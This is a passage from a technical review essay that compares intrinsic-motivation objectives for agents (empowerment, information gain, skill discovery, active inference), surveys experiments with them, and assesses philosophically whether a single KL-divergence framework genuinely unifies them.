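Nuijten and Lukashchuk also derived a way to minimise the objective by message passing, in which each part of the model does a local calculation and sends the result to its neighbours. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of states, and they had no working form for some of the parts. Waldeck (2026), in *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing*, recounts how Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) then built the corrections into the model's existing factors in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*. This let the agent plan with ordinary message passing, but it had to be given a finite list of models in advance, one of which was correct.

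Waldeck extends the method to an agent that has to learn how its sensors or its actions work. The usual shortcut treats the parameters as independent of future inputs, so no future input can change the agent's beliefs about them and the novelty term is zero. Kenny faced the same problem with hidden states. Waldeck gives each future time step its own copy of the parameters, starting from the agent's current beliefs, and lets the imagined input at that step update only that copy. This restores the information gain, but the planner assigns a fifth look at the same unknown cell as much information gain as the first. Replanning after every real step limits the error.

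In one test, the agent had to learn what its sensor reports in each cell of a small grid. A short route to the goal led through fog, where the agent could lose track of its position, and a longer route was clear. The agent reached the goal in 95.8 per cent of episodes (100 episodes for each of five random seeds), compared with 81.4 per cent for a planner that had preferences and the planning correction but no information terms. When Waldeck removed the novelty terms and kept the ambiguity penalty, the agent never reached the goal. Every unvisited cell looked ambiguous, so the agent kept bumping into a wall beside its starting point.

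In a second test, the agent had to learn where its moves led. It could take a route that worked half the time or a safe detour through doors it had never tried. The full method took the detour in all 300 episodes, while the planner without information terms reached the goal in only 146. But the full method still always took the detour when Waldeck prevented it from learning, because the action prior rewards unpredictable changes of state and the untried doors were the least predictable part of the grid. Once Waldeck removed that reward, the agent that couldn't learn never reached the goal, and the agent that could learn took the detour in 298 episodes. This comparison, unlike the full method's perfect score, shows that novelty alone can produce the detour.

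The advantage depends on conditions that Waldeck designed into both grids: exploring was safe, the unknown area was small, and knowing the model changed the best route.

### The same machinery with other motives

If the priors supply the motivation, the rest of active inference should work with a different one. Biehl and colleagues (2018) had already argued that it does, in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*. They explicitly model a perception–action loop, in which an environment produces inputs, an agent stores them in memory and its actions affect the environment. They then separate the part of active inference that predicts the consequences of actions from the part that scores those predictions. The score can then be either empowerment or predictive information, which measures how much past inputs reveal about future ones.

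Their construction does not prove that any particular motive is preferable. They say it benefits research on intrinsic motivation, which usually does not specify how an agent should make inferences and choose actions.

Epistemic priors allow the same substitution. Suppose an agent chooses between the room with four working buttons and the room with the random lamp, and presses the buttons evenly in either. If the designer replaces the epistemic priors with a factor of $2^{I(a;x)}$ and gives the agent no other preferences, the controllable room has a weight of 4 and the noisy one a weight of 1. Under variational inference, the agent then chooses the controllable room with probability 4/5.

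### Starting from the ability to reach goals

Modirshanechi and colleagues derive skill information from the practical requirement that an agent be able to reach any goal it is given. Their main results assume finite sets of states, actions and skills. They also assume that every state can be a goal, that all goals and all skills are equally likely, and that a fixed rule assigns one skill to each goal.

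They define goal sensitivity as the average gain from pursuing the goal one has been given instead of a goal chosen at random. Let $J(g\mid g')$ be the agent's score for goal $g$ when it pursues $g'$, and let there be $N$ states. Then

$$C=\frac1N\sum_g J(g\mid g)-\frac1{N^2}\sum_{g,g'}J(g\mid g').$$

If the agent has to be at the goal at a set time, its average performance equals $C+1/N$. This is because the agent ends up in exactly one state whatever it pursues, so it hits a randomly chosen goal with probability $1/N$. The same equation holds if the goal stays in place and gives a reward on every visit, with later visits discounted. In both cases, maximising control in this sense is the same as maximising performance.

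A second theorem connects performance to the information between the goal and the resulting state. In the earlier example of four noisy buttons, each button lights its own lamp 70 per cent of the time. If the goals are the four lamps, goal sensitivity is 0.45. The theorem implies that any agent with this success rate has between 0.64 and 1.40 bits of information, provided that it never reaches a goal more often by pursuing a different one. The noisy buttons are at the lower limit. Conversely, an agent with 0.64 bits has a success rate between 40 and 70 per cent. More information raises the minimum success rate but does not determine the actual rate.

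The skills learned in training have to be the ones needed to reach goals later. If the fixed rule uses all skills equally often, the information measured in training equals the information between goals and outcomes. If it rarely uses some skills, the two quantities can differ, and adding more distinct skills may not help.

The link is weaker when the agent only has to reach the goal at some point within a time window. Goal sensitivity then sets a lower limit on performance, but the policy with the highest sensitivity isn't always the best. No existing skill-discovery objective matches this task exactly. The best policy can also depend on how success is defined. For example, an agent crossing a river can jump, which is fast but seldom works, or walk to a bridge, which is slow but reliable. The better choice depends on how the task rewards time.

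This derivation gives a reason to value skill information, which the joint divergence does not.

### Prediction and control through an interface

*Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) examines when an agent that maximises one of these quantities will also do well on another. The theory covers finite worlds and a fixed number of steps. A hidden variable, set at the start, contains all the environment's randomness, so that variable and the agent's choices determine everything that follows. The agent senses and acts through "bridge interfaces", which it only partly controls. For example, a person can decide where to look but not whether something blocks the view.

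Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be two objectives, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $\Omega$ be the difference between the largest and smallest values of $J_1-J_2$ over all available policies. Csaky proves that a policy within $\eta$ of the best for $J_1$ is within $\eta+\Omega$ of the best for $J_2$. If an agent's control score exceeds its prediction score by the same amount, say 0.3, under every policy, then $\Omega$ is zero and the same policy is best for both. But a policy that is best for one score may be far from the best for the other, even if the two scores nearly agree under that policy, because they may differ widely under the policies the agent rejected.

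Csaky then shows that prediction and empowerment can differ by any number of bits. An agent can identify any number of hidden bits without being able to affect anything, and it can control any number of bits without learning anything about the hidden variable. It can also predict perfectly without learning. An agent that has to predict whether a lamp will be on can find out how the lamp works, or it can switch the lamp off and predict darkness, which Csaky calls overwriting. In general, an agent that perfectly predicts a final state must hold at least as much information about the initial state as the final state preserves, and overwriting preserves none.

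In small exact examples, these separations cause agents to fail. The task depends on 4 hidden bits, so guessing succeeds 6.2 per cent of the time. An agent that maximises empowerment takes control of 8 irrelevant bits and does no better than guessing. An agent that maximises information gain one step ahead also fails when it must first take an uninformative action to gain access to a sensor. Csaky's method, Bridge-Gap Pursuit, succeeds every time. It rewards the agent for reducing its uncertainty about the relevant hidden bits and for gaining access to useful sensors, and penalises control over things that don't matter.

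The comparison gives Bridge-Gap Pursuit an advantage, because the designer specifies which hidden bits are relevant and the method can calculate every quantity exactly. Csaky acknowledges that choosing the target is a normative decision, and that an active inference planner with a long enough horizon could match the method in some of the examples. Still, the examples show that empowerment, prediction and information gain aren't interchangeable without further assumptions about the environment.

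### What follows when several principles give the same terms

Mutual information appears in all these theories, but this is weak evidence for any of them, because it appears whenever an objective compares a variable's average log probability with and without knowledge of another variable. Each theory also depends on a choice made outside the theory. Epistemic priors need an exponent, Biehl and colleagues' agent needs a motive, control maximisation needs a definition of reaching a goal, and Csaky's method needs a relevant target.

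The principles do differ in how much weight they give to information and in what else they reward, so they can lead to different behaviour. An agent might look through the clean window because it minimises expected free energy, because it has the 2026 epistemic priors, or because it wants a reward that depends on the switch. If the knowledge no longer has any later use, the reward maximiser has no reason to look. If the window's accuracy drops to 85 per cent, the agent with the 2026 priors moves to the painted window. An agent that minimises expected free energy with equal preferences over the two readings still chooses the clean window, where its expected free energy is 0.61 bits, against 1 bit at the painted one.

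## What have experiments shown about agents that pursue these objectives?

A direct test of APD would train one agent on the full joint divergence and others on its separate terms, then compare them in the same environments. Hafner and colleagues ran no experiments, and none of the studies below makes that comparison. Most test a single term, such as empowerment. A few add two terms together or compare a divergence with its parts, and these come closest to testing the unification.

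### Information gain added to a task reward

*Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* starts from a joint divergence over inputs, hidden states, model parameters and plans, but the agent in its experiments has a simpler objective. The agent sees the true state, so only the parameters $w$ of its model are uncertain, and it has preferences only about the reward $r$. If a step leads to state $s$, its cost is

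$$\mathrm{E}\,\mathrm{KL}[p(r\mid s,w)\,\|\,\tau(r)]-I(s;w).$$

A full joint divergence would also compare the states with preferred states. With uniform preferences, that comparison would reward noisy states as much as informative ones, as it did in the room with the random lamp. Omitting it preserves the incentive to gain information.

The clearest result comes from Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill and gets a reward only at the top. The agent that sought information gain performed optimally after a single episode. A version without information gain stayed in the states that random actions can reach, and on average it didn't learn the task within 25 episodes. Neither did a version that sought transitions with high predicted variance, which noise can raise just as it can raise input entropy.

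In Cup Catch, where the reward is also rare, all three versions did equally well after about 20 episodes. The paper suggests that random actions find this reward easily enough.

The other two tests provide weaker evidence about information gain. On Half Cheetah, a simulated runner with frequent rewards, the agent did much better after 100 episodes than soft actor-critic. But soft actor-critic doesn't plan with a learned model, and the paper didn't test a reward-only version of its own agent on this task, so the improvement may not come from information gain. In a maze without rewards, the agent was compared only with random actions. The evidence for the information term comes mainly from Mountain Car, with five training runs. The experiments tested reward with and without information gain about parameters, but none included an empowerment term.

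A single objective might also make agents easier to tune. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) points out that a designer could in principle adjust all of an agent's settings by gradient descent on expected free energy, instead of by resource-intensive trial and error, but that researchers had done very little work on this.

### Curiosity and empowerment in the same agent

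Magrans de Abril and Kanai (2018), in *A unified strategy for implementing curiosity and empowerment driven reinforcement learning*, derived both motives from directed information. Empowerment is the flow from actions to states, and curiosity is the flow from states to actions, which Abel and colleagues later called plasticity. The curiosity reward for one step is

$$I(s_{t+1};a_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

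One experiment tested the objective in a deterministic world of three connected rooms. The present state and action determine the next state there, so the information term in the formula is zero. The agent was instead driven by an approximation of that term. Its reward was the prediction error of an ordinary model minus $\alpha$ times the error of a model that was also given the next action. The derivation gives $\alpha=1$, but the agent learned a better model of the rooms as $\alpha$ rose towards 7.

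Even at $\alpha=7$, the model's mean squared error was 0.87, compared with 0.67 for an agent acting entirely at random. The curious agent's error fell to 0.55 only when the share of random actions was raised from half to nine tenths. Magrans de Abril and Kanai explain that random walks covered the whole world because each episode began in a random place. When every episode began in the bottom room, the random agent reached the top room only 145 times in 150,000 episodes, less often than the curious agent did at any value of $\alpha$.

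For empowerment, Magrans de Abril and Kanai took the model that the curious agent had learned and used it to reward a second agent, which went to the doorways. They never combined curiosity and empowerment in one reward. As a next step, they proposed a learning system that would set the weights between the two. Deriving both from one divergence would remove the need to choose those weights.

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, combined empowerment and information gain in one reward. Their grid world had walls, lava that ended the episode, and ice on which the agent could not control its direction. The first agent kept a table of how often each action had led to each result. Its empowerment reward was the channel capacity of a single action, and its information gain was the expected change in its predictions. It ran for 10,000 steps in each of five rounds.

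With information gain alone, the agent discovered the most states, but it kept returning to the ice to improve its predictions and often slid into the lava. With empowerment alone, it stayed in its starting state, because any familiar cell without ice already offered the maximum empowerment. That maximum is $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, since the agent can turn left, turn right or move forward. Unvisited cells seemed uncontrollable because the agent's model gave every result there the same probability. With the sum of the two rewards, the agent explored most of the world and avoided the ice once it had recognised the ice as uncontrollable. This agent discovered more states per death than the others.

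The second agent, DreamerV3, had to learn its own representation from images, and combining the rewards gave it a smaller advantage. Mantiuk and colleagues also trained agents without task rewards in four more environments, then tested them on new layouts with a task reward. Information gain worked better in predictable environments and empowerment in random ones. Combined rewards were generally at least as good as either alone.

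In one of the random environments, the agent seeking information gain watched randomly moving walls and rarely reached the goal. Its reward was the divergence between its belief about the current state after seeing an image and its prediction beforehand. Walls that move at random provide information about the current state at every step, so the agent could keep earning reward by watching them. A reward for information about how the environment works would instead run out as the agent learned. Mantiuk and colleagues say that in practice information gain often confuses uncertainty that an agent can reduce with noise that it can't, but here the reward correctly measured information about the current state.

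These experiments test two of APD's information terms together, without a control term. They also don't support the derived weights, because expanding a KL divergence gives a sum, and the product of the two rewards worked about as well as the sum in the new layouts. An agent with APD's control term and uniform preferences would have had no reason to avoid the ice just because it was uncontrollable, since unpredictable results raise input entropy.

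Mantiuk and colleagues, not DreamerV3's developers, added these rewards to the agent. Hafner's own Minecraft result with DreamerV3 relied on task rewards, so it isn't evidence for the information terms that APD recommends.

### A divergence compared with its parts

Hafner is also a co-author of an experiment that is closer to APD. Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, wanted an agent to take control of things that it can't always see. The agent has a belief $q_t(z)$ about the hidden state at each step $t$, and $\bar q(z)$ is the average of its beliefs so far in the episode. Their main reward, IC2, is

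$$-\mathrm{KL}[q_t(z)\,\|\,\bar q(z)]=\mathrm{E}[\log\bar q(z)]-\mathrm{E}[\log q_t(z)].$$

This has the form of APD's latent preferences, with the agent's own history as the target. The first term on the right, which Rhinehart and colleagues call niche creation, rewards familiar states. The second rewards uncertainty. The team tested IC2 against niche creation alone, a reward for certainty, information gain about the state, and the sum of niche creation and information gain. They also compared it with SMiRL, an earlier method by Berseth and colleagues that rewards unsurprising observations.

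Suppose a particle jumps at random between two positions at every step, and the agent can ignore it, watch it or stop it permanently. For each choice, the table gives the long-run value of each reward per step, in bits.

| Reward | Never look | Watch | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| IC2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Niche creation | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Certainty | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Information gain | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Niche creation plus information gain | −1 | 0 | 0 |
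| SMiRL | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The agent ranks stopping the particle above both alternatives only when niche creation is its sole objective. When information gain is added, watching the particle becomes as good as stopping it, because the particle's unpredictability reduces familiarity by as much as it increases information gain. The same cancellation occurs in the joint divergence.

Rhinehart and colleagues trained the agents in three environments. The first had an empty room and a busy room with moving particles that the agent could stop. Its larger version had five particles, and the agent saw only 25 of 225 cells at a time. The second was a scene from the video game Doom in which monsters approach from all sides, and the third was a 3D room with a bouncing box. After 5 million steps, the researchers evaluated each reward on 150 episodes from three training runs.

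Agents rewarded only for information gain found the moving objects and watched them without interfering. The SMiRL agent often hid in the empty room. An agent rewarded for empowerment, using a method by Zhao and colleagues, looked at the objects slightly more often than a random agent in two of the environments but didn't control them. IC2 and the sum of niche creation and information gain gave the best control overall.

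Niche creation alone did worse than the example suggests. In Doom, the agent with only this objective shot the first monsters it saw and then turned back and forth over the area it had cleared, while the IC2 agent kept turning and shooting. Rhinehart and colleagues attribute the difference to IC2's reward for uncertainty, which encourages exploration. If so, the extra term helps by changing what the agent encounters during training, even though it makes the final objective less specific.

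The tie between watching and stopping seems to show up in behaviour. The agent with the summed reward mostly watched the monsters in Doom. In the 3D room, it trapped the box against a wall but didn't freeze it, so the box kept bouncing between the wall and the agent. Rhinehart and colleagues suspect that the remaining movement kept giving the agent information gain.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a whole divergence against its parts, but the divergence covers only beliefs about hidden states. APD recommends training the representation and the policy together, which this experiment didn't do. The environment model learned from data collected by the main policy and by a separate policy that sought information gain about the model's parameters, but the main policy's reward didn't directly shape the representation.

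### What maximally informative skills leave out

Experiments on skill discovery usually test only the information between a skill and its results. Maximising this information doesn't give an agent the best skill for every later task. Suppose three buttons each light their own lamp with probability 0.8 and each of the other two lamps with probability 0.1. A fourth button lights lamp 1 or lamp 2 with equal probability and never lights lamp 3. Pressing the first three equally often gives the maximum information, 0.66 bits, and any use of the fourth lowers it. An agent that learns the most informative skills therefore drops the fourth button. If its later task is to light any lamp except lamp 3, its best remaining skill succeeds 90 per cent of the time, while the fourth button would always succeed.

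This limit doesn't depend on the training method. If a skill can end in $N$ states, the agent never needs more than $N$ distinct skills to reach the maximum, although many more behaviours may each be best for some reward.

Informative skills do provide a good starting point for learning. Ji and colleagues proved in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that the maximum information is the radius of the set of outcomes an agent can bring about. In the example, choosing among the three skills at random lights each lamp a third of the time. The first three buttons are 0.66 bits from this average and the fourth is 0.58 bits away. No other starting distribution has a smaller worst-case divergence. Modirshanechi and colleagues cite work in which the learned distribution of skills minimises a form of regret, meaning the performance an agent loses by not starting with the best policy. This kind of guarantee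 is about how well an agent can adapt, so the agent may still need more training before it can do the task.

Even this requires skills that differ in ways that matter. Two recent methods, METRA and contrastive successor features, restrict how an agent may tell its skills apart. They represent each skill as a direction $z$ and score a transition from state $s$ to state $s'$ by

$$z^\top(\phi(s')-\phi(s)),$$

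where $\phi$ is a learned representation. A high score requires the agent to keep moving in the skill's direction within that representation, which favours skills that spread out through the environment.

### Empowerment in larger environments

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds on these methods to pursue potential empowerment. Its method, SEE, trains two policies. In each episode, the first policy controls the agent for 100 steps, and then the second carries out a randomly drawn skill. A classifier learns to identify the skill from the state where it started and the states that followed. The better it can do this across many skills, the more options the starting state offers, so the average skill value there estimates potential empowerment. The first policy receives this estimate as its reward.

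In simulation, a four-legged robot went to the middle of an arena, from which it could walk in any direction. When the designers measured empowerment only by the position of a ball, the robot went to the ball and used its skills to kick it in different directions. A robot gripper went to a group of blocks and stayed beside them. With two earlier methods for potential empowerment, by Mohamed and Rezende and by Zhao and colleagues, the walking robot barely moved, and the robots didn't reliably stay near the ball or the blocks.

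The largest test was in Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft with 22 achievements, such as collecting wood and making a pickaxe. With no task reward, agents trained with SEE unlocked seven or eight achievements per episode after about a billion steps. The best earlier method without task rewards unlocked about 5.5 with the same amount of training. The SEE agents also avoided and killed enemies, and early in training they learned to build shelters out of plants and crafting tables. An agent rewarded for staying alive survived but didn't learn the more complicated crafting.

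The choice of inputs explains part of this success. In Crafter, Ji and colleagues measured empowerment only over the 12 features of the agent's inventory. They left out health and hunger because precise control over these would include skills that harm the agent. Many of the game's achievements consist of collecting or making things, which changes the inventory, so an agent that maximizes control over its inventory will tend to unlock them.

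In another comparison, the version that unlocked the most achievements did not keep to the information bound on empowerment. This bound compares the classifier's score for the actual skill with its average score over random skills. Skill-discovery methods often drop the average because it discourages exploration. When Ji and colleagues left it out throughout training, agents unlocked more than nine achievements, but the objective no longer gave a valid estimate of empowerment. When they included it from the start, agents unlocked far fewer. SEE introduces the average gradually as a compromise.

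In continuous environments, Ji and colleagues also had to add noise to the states given to the classifier. Without it, the classifier can distinguish skills by tiny movements, so the information increases while the agent hardly does anything. A more flexible classifier than the one above also made training less stable and the behaviour worse. These results fit the theoretical point that a tiny region can have high empowerment.

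SEE tests potential empowerment, which the joint divergence doesn't produce. SEE has no term for information gain and no control term that could cancel the information between skills and outcomes.

Kobayashi (2026), in *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling*, separates the terms further by keeping empowerment out of the reward. A policy trained with soft actor-critic proposes several actions for the task, and the agent is more likely to pick those that score higher on empowerment. Kobayashi argues that a bonus in the reward takes effect only after the agent updates its estimates of future reward, whereas a designer can change this selection rule immediately. The method also divides each score by the proposals' average score, because the scale of empowerment varies from state to state. Kobayashi reports better performance on complex simulated locomotion tasks.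 These experiments test empowerment as an aid to a task reward, with a weight that a designer can adjust at any time, so they do not support fixed weights derived from a single divergence.

### Do people seek empowerment?

Researchers have also used empowerment to explain human behaviour. Mantiuk and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Brändle and colleagues concluded that empowerment contributes to how people explore a creative video game. Ji and colleagues cite work by Yiu and colleagues, who report that children and adults are sensitive to controllability and variability when they intervene to learn about causes.

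Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, compare empowerment with information gain as explanations of people's choices. They distinguish control over the environment from control over one's own model of it. The second, which they call representational empowerment, is

$$\max_{p(u)} I(u;m'),$$

where $u$ is a sequence of changes to the model and $m'$ is the model that results. A representation scores highly if a person can reliably turn it into many different useful models. Dai and colleagues measure usefulness by which goals a person could achieve with each model.

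Seventy participants investigated how the temperature, colour and weight of flasks affected one another. At each step, they chose which property of which flask to change and whether to observe the results in coarse, medium or fine detail. Finer observations distinguished more values but were noisier. After each of four tasks, participants had to use what they had learned to reach specific goals, such as bringing a flask to a given weight.

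Participants chose the medium level 43 per cent of the time, the fine level 38 per cent and the coarse level 19 per cent. Over the four tasks, their use of the medium level rose from 35 to 46 per cent. People who used it more also achieved more goals, though the correlation was only 0.24. Among the explanations that Dai and colleagues compared, representational empowerment best predicted the level of detail people chose, and ordinary empowerment best predicted which property they changed. Combining the two gave the best prediction of both choices.

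This is evidence that empowerment describes what people did in this task better than information gain does. It is weaker evidence that people value empowerment for its own sake, because participants knew they would have to reach goals, and Dai and colleagues' measure scores a representation by the goals it makes achievable. Someone who only wanted to do well in the final tests would therefore have a reason to make similar choices. A version of the task without those tests could help separate the two motives.

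## What does the unification explain, and what does it rename?

None of these experiments could have counted against the joint divergence itself, because if the agents or participants had behaved differently, a theorist could have chosen a different target. Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that the KL divergence can describe any system that has settled into a stable pattern, "trivially by choosing its actual distribution as the target".

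Suppose a faulty robot has four buttons and always presses the fourth. If the target gives button 4 a probability of 1, the divergence is zero and the robot is a perfect minimiser. A thermostat or a stone can be made a perfect minimiser in the same way. The argument doesn't favour the KL divergence, since any measure of difference that is zero only for equal distributions would fit the robot just as well. Because the theorist has to watch the robot before writing the target, the description can't be used to predict what the robot will do.

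Nobody proposes to use APD in this way. But a milder form of the same move appears in some of its derivations.

### Writing any objective as a divergence

APD recovers ordinary reward maximisation by copying the agent's own controlled dynamics into the target, which cancels the entropy. The device works for any score $f(x,z)$ whose average a designer wants to maximise. Set

$$\tau(x,z)=p(x,z)\,e^{f(x,z)},$$

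and the divergence becomes

$$\mathrm{E}[\log p(x,z)-\log p(x,z)-f(x,z)]=-\mathrm{E}[f(x,z)].$$

The score can be a reward, an information bound or the number of times the agent hits a wall. The target changes whenever the agent's behaviour does, because $p$ contains the policy.

A designer can also adjust one term at a time, because multiplying the target by a factor subtracts the average log of that factor from the objective.

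| Starting objective | Extra factor in the target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| KL control | $p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ at each step | Expected reward |
| Joint divergence | $p(x\mid z)$ | Expected free energy, $G$ |
| Joint divergence | $p(x)$ | Free energy of the future, $F$ |
| Skill discovery, action entropy weighted 1 | $\pi(a\mid x,z)^{0.9}$ | Action entropy weighted 0.1 |
| Information bound weighted 1 | $\big(q(z\mid x)/p(z)\big)^{\lambda-1}$ | Information bound weighted $\lambda$ |

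$G$, $F$ and the joint divergence give three different rankings of the clean, dirty and painted windows onto the hidden switch. Yet all three are joint divergences if the target may contain parts of the actual distribution. Knowing that an agent minimises a divergence therefore isn't enough to predict which window it will look through.

For DIAYN, the skill-discovery method, we can choose a target that reproduces the objective without learning anything about skills. A strict derivation gets the weights on DIAYN's terms wrong by a factor of up to 2,000. The weights are right if the target is instead the product of the skill predictor's probability at every step, the policy raised to the power 0.9, and the environment's dynamics. Leaving discounting aside, the divergence is then exactly DIAYN's objective, up to a constant.

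The device also has a cost that is easy to miss, because it works only if the target stays unnormalised. Suppose lamp 1 has a reward of $\ln 3$, lamp 2 has none, and the agent lights lamp 1 with probability $q$. The unnormalised target gives $-q\ln 3$, which is lowest when the agent always lights lamp 1. If the designer divides the target by its sum, $1+2q$, so that it becomes a proper distribution, the divergence is

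$$\ln(1+2q)-q\ln 3.$$

This is zero whether the agent always lights lamp 1 or always lights lamp 2. A true divergence from this target therefore has the same value for the best policy and the worst. So the formula that recovers expected reward doesn't behave like a divergence, although it looks like one.

### What philosophers ask of a unification

Friedman (1974) argued in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* that science explains by reducing the number of independent phenomena that people have to accept as given. His example is the kinetic theory of gases. If the motion of molecules yielded only the Boyle–Charles law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, physicists would have replaced one brute fact with another. But the same laws of mechanics also yield Graham's law of diffusion, the heat capacities of gases and the orbits of the planets.

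Friedman rules out unifying laws merely by joining them with "and". The grounds for accepting Boyle's law are not grounds for accepting Graham's, so their conjunction still counts as two laws.

APD's list of targets looks much like such a conjunction. A designer may have good reasons to use a predictor of actions as the target and still have no reason to use a world model as one. A list of one divergence and a separate target for each objective is no shorter than the original list of objectives. The list does get shorter in one case, because a single target, a model in which latents produce inputs, yields both variational inference about the past and an information gain term for the future. This reduction is real even though the information gain cancels in the total.

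Kitcher's *Explanatory Unification* (1981) also treated explanation as unification. According to Gijsbers's *Explanation and determination* (2011), the theory holds that a good systematisation derives many conclusions from few patterns of argument, and that the patterns must be stringent. Kitcher saw that the pattern "A, therefore A" threatens this account, since it derives every accepted fact from itself. He therefore called a unification spurious if changing only the rules for filling in the pattern's blanks would let someone derive any sentence they liked.

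APD with unrestricted targets is a pattern of this kind. The blank is the target, and $p\,e^f$ fills it for any $f$.

Failing this rule isn't conclusive, however, because Gijsbers shows that some good explanations fail it and some bad ones pass. "This rose is red because John planted it and John plants only red roses" is a good explanation, but it fails because an argument of that form could deliver any conclusion. "This is bigger than the moon, therefore this is bigger than the moon" passes. Gijsbers finds a more promising account in the work of Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert, in which adding a hypothesis reduces unification by more than deriving a single fact increases it. On that account, a target invented to derive one objective reduces unification, and a target increases it only if several objectives follow from it.

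Even a successful unification may not explain anything. We can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the flagpole's height and the sun's position, or the height from the shadow, but only the first calculation explains its result. Gijsbers argues that unification can't account for this asymmetry. Scores and targets can likewise be calculated from each other, since $f=\log\tau-\log p$. We therefore can't tell from the algebra whether an agent explores because it minimises a divergence, or merely fits that description because it explores. We can find out from the training code if the agent is artificial, but for an animal someone would have to find the mechanism.

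In *Bayesian Cognitive Science, Unification, and Explanation*, Colombo and Hartmann similarly warn that the link between unification and explanation is far from obvious for Bayesian models of the mind, citing the philosopher Margaret Morrison's work of 2000. Their main example is a rule for combining sources of information that weights each source in proportion to its reliability, defined as one divided by its variance. If sight has a variance of 1 and touch a variance of 4, the best estimate of an object's height gives sight 80 per cent of the weight and has a variance of 0.8.

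People come close to following this rule when they judge heights by sight and touch together, and when they correct a reaching movement. The rule also predicts fairly well how groups of three to ten people pool their judgements about a faint signal. A committee and a visual system presumably have no mechanism in common. Colombo and Hartmann conclude that the mathematics, rather than a hypothesis about causes, unifies these cases. They still think such models are useful, because a model that predicts behaviour in many tasks suggests what to look for in the brain. Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018) later deny, in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, that the Bayesian approach is simpler, more unifying or more rational than its alternatives.

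The reliability rule's advantage over an unrestricted divergence is that data can contradict it. In one experiment, pairs of people with unequal ability gave too much weight to the weaker partner, and a different model predicted their decisions better. A theorist free to choose any target distribution could have fitted that result without abandoning any claim.

### The free energy principle and its defence

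Karl Friston's free energy principle, which inspired APD, has faced this criticism for years. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) describes the principle's generality as the core of the complaint. In *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, Gershman (2019) finds that what the principle predicts depends on which assumptions a researcher adds.

Predictive coding, the theory that some pathways in the brain carry predictions and others carry errors, is an example. Many people regard it as the free energy principle's main success, but to derive it, Friston and others also had to assume a hierarchical model, beliefs that are Gaussian and independent of one another, a quadratic approximation to the free energy, and gradient descent. Evidence for predictive coding supports the principle and these assumptions together, and contrary evidence would not have shown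 which of them was wrong.

Gershman makes the same point about preferences. If a theorist may choose the probabilities to fit the utilities, then active inference is Bayesian decision theory in another notation. Conversely, information gain is a special case of expected utility, in which the utility of an observation is how much it changes the agent's beliefs. Kuhn quotes active inference researchers who say that any reinforcement learning algorithm can in theory be rewritten as an active inference one. When two theories can each express the other, doing so is not evidence for either.

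Some of these equivalences are nearly trivial. Gershman states that minimising expected free energy is the same as maximising information gain if the agent's policy fully determines what it observes. This is true only because both quantities are then zero. The agent learns nothing from an observation it could already predict with certainty.

The defenders accept much of this. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) call the principle "(almost) tautological" and compare it to the principle of least action in physics. Least action gives a ball's trajectory only after a physicist has specified the ball and the forces on it. Similarly, they argue, a researcher who commits to a specific model of an agent has a specific theory that experiments can refute.

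This reply is logically correct, but mechanics became accepted because a few laws of force, fixed in advance, fit an enormous number of cases. Physicists don't choose a new law of gravity for each ball. The equivalent for APD would be a small set of targets that researchers fix before they see the behaviour. Kenny also points out that the principle is too general to give a precise definition of expected free energy, and therefore can't resolve the dispute over which definition is correct.

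The philosophers' arguments and this exchange suggest four tests for APD: whether it excludes any objective, whether it determines the weights of the terms, whether it predicts anything that wasn't built into it, and whether it helps people build better agents.

### Does it exclude any objective?

With unrestricted targets it excludes nothing, including the agents that its own recommendations warn against. Suppose the target for future inputs is

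$$\tau(x_>\mid x_<,z)=p(x_>\mid x_<,z)\,e^{r(x_>)}.$$

The future part of the divergence is then just $-\mathrm{E}[r(x_>)]$. An agent with learned representations and a task reward but no information gain therefore also minimises a joint divergence.

If the target can't depend on the policy, the framework excludes some objectives. Suppose a fixed target gives two lamps the same probability. Always lighting the same lamp gives a divergence of 1 bit, whichever lamp it is, but choosing at random gives zero. So whenever two different outcomes tie under a fixed target, a mixture of them has a lower divergence than either one. An ordinary reward maximiser is indifferent between the mixture and either outcome, so no fixed target reproduces its preferences exactly. A fixed target also excludes a net reward for information, which is a difficulty for a theory meant to account for curiosity.

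Learned targets fall between the two. A flexible predictor can adapt to whatever the agent does, so only the parts the designer holds fixed rule anything out. In the empowerment target, the fixed part is the uniform preference over inputs. This is why an agent with an accurate predictor chose between the controllable room and the noisy one based only on the variety of the lamps.

### Does it fix the weights?

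A fixed target gives every term a weight of 1, so the designer has to tune the scale of the reward instead of the weight of a bonus. Doubling the reward before putting it into the target halves the relative weight of every other term, and the divergence doesn't determine which scale is right.

This causes a more serious problem for theories of human behaviour. The problem is clearest in expected free energy, where information has a net weight. Suppose a person draws plans with probabilities proportional to $2^{-G}$ and lights lamp 1 nine times in ten. Their desire distribution must then be 90/10. If the same person has no preference between readings, they should choose the clean window over the dirty one 59 per cent of the time.

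But the person may be twice as sensitive to the score and draw plans in proportion to $2^{-2G}$. A desire distribution of 75/25 then produces exactly the same choices between the lamps, but the clean window's share rises to 68 per cent. The equal weighting of information and preference therefore gives a definite number only if a researcher can measure the sensitivity separately. The experiment would then be a good one, because the joint divergence predicts no preference between these two windows.

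### Does it predict anything that nobody put in?

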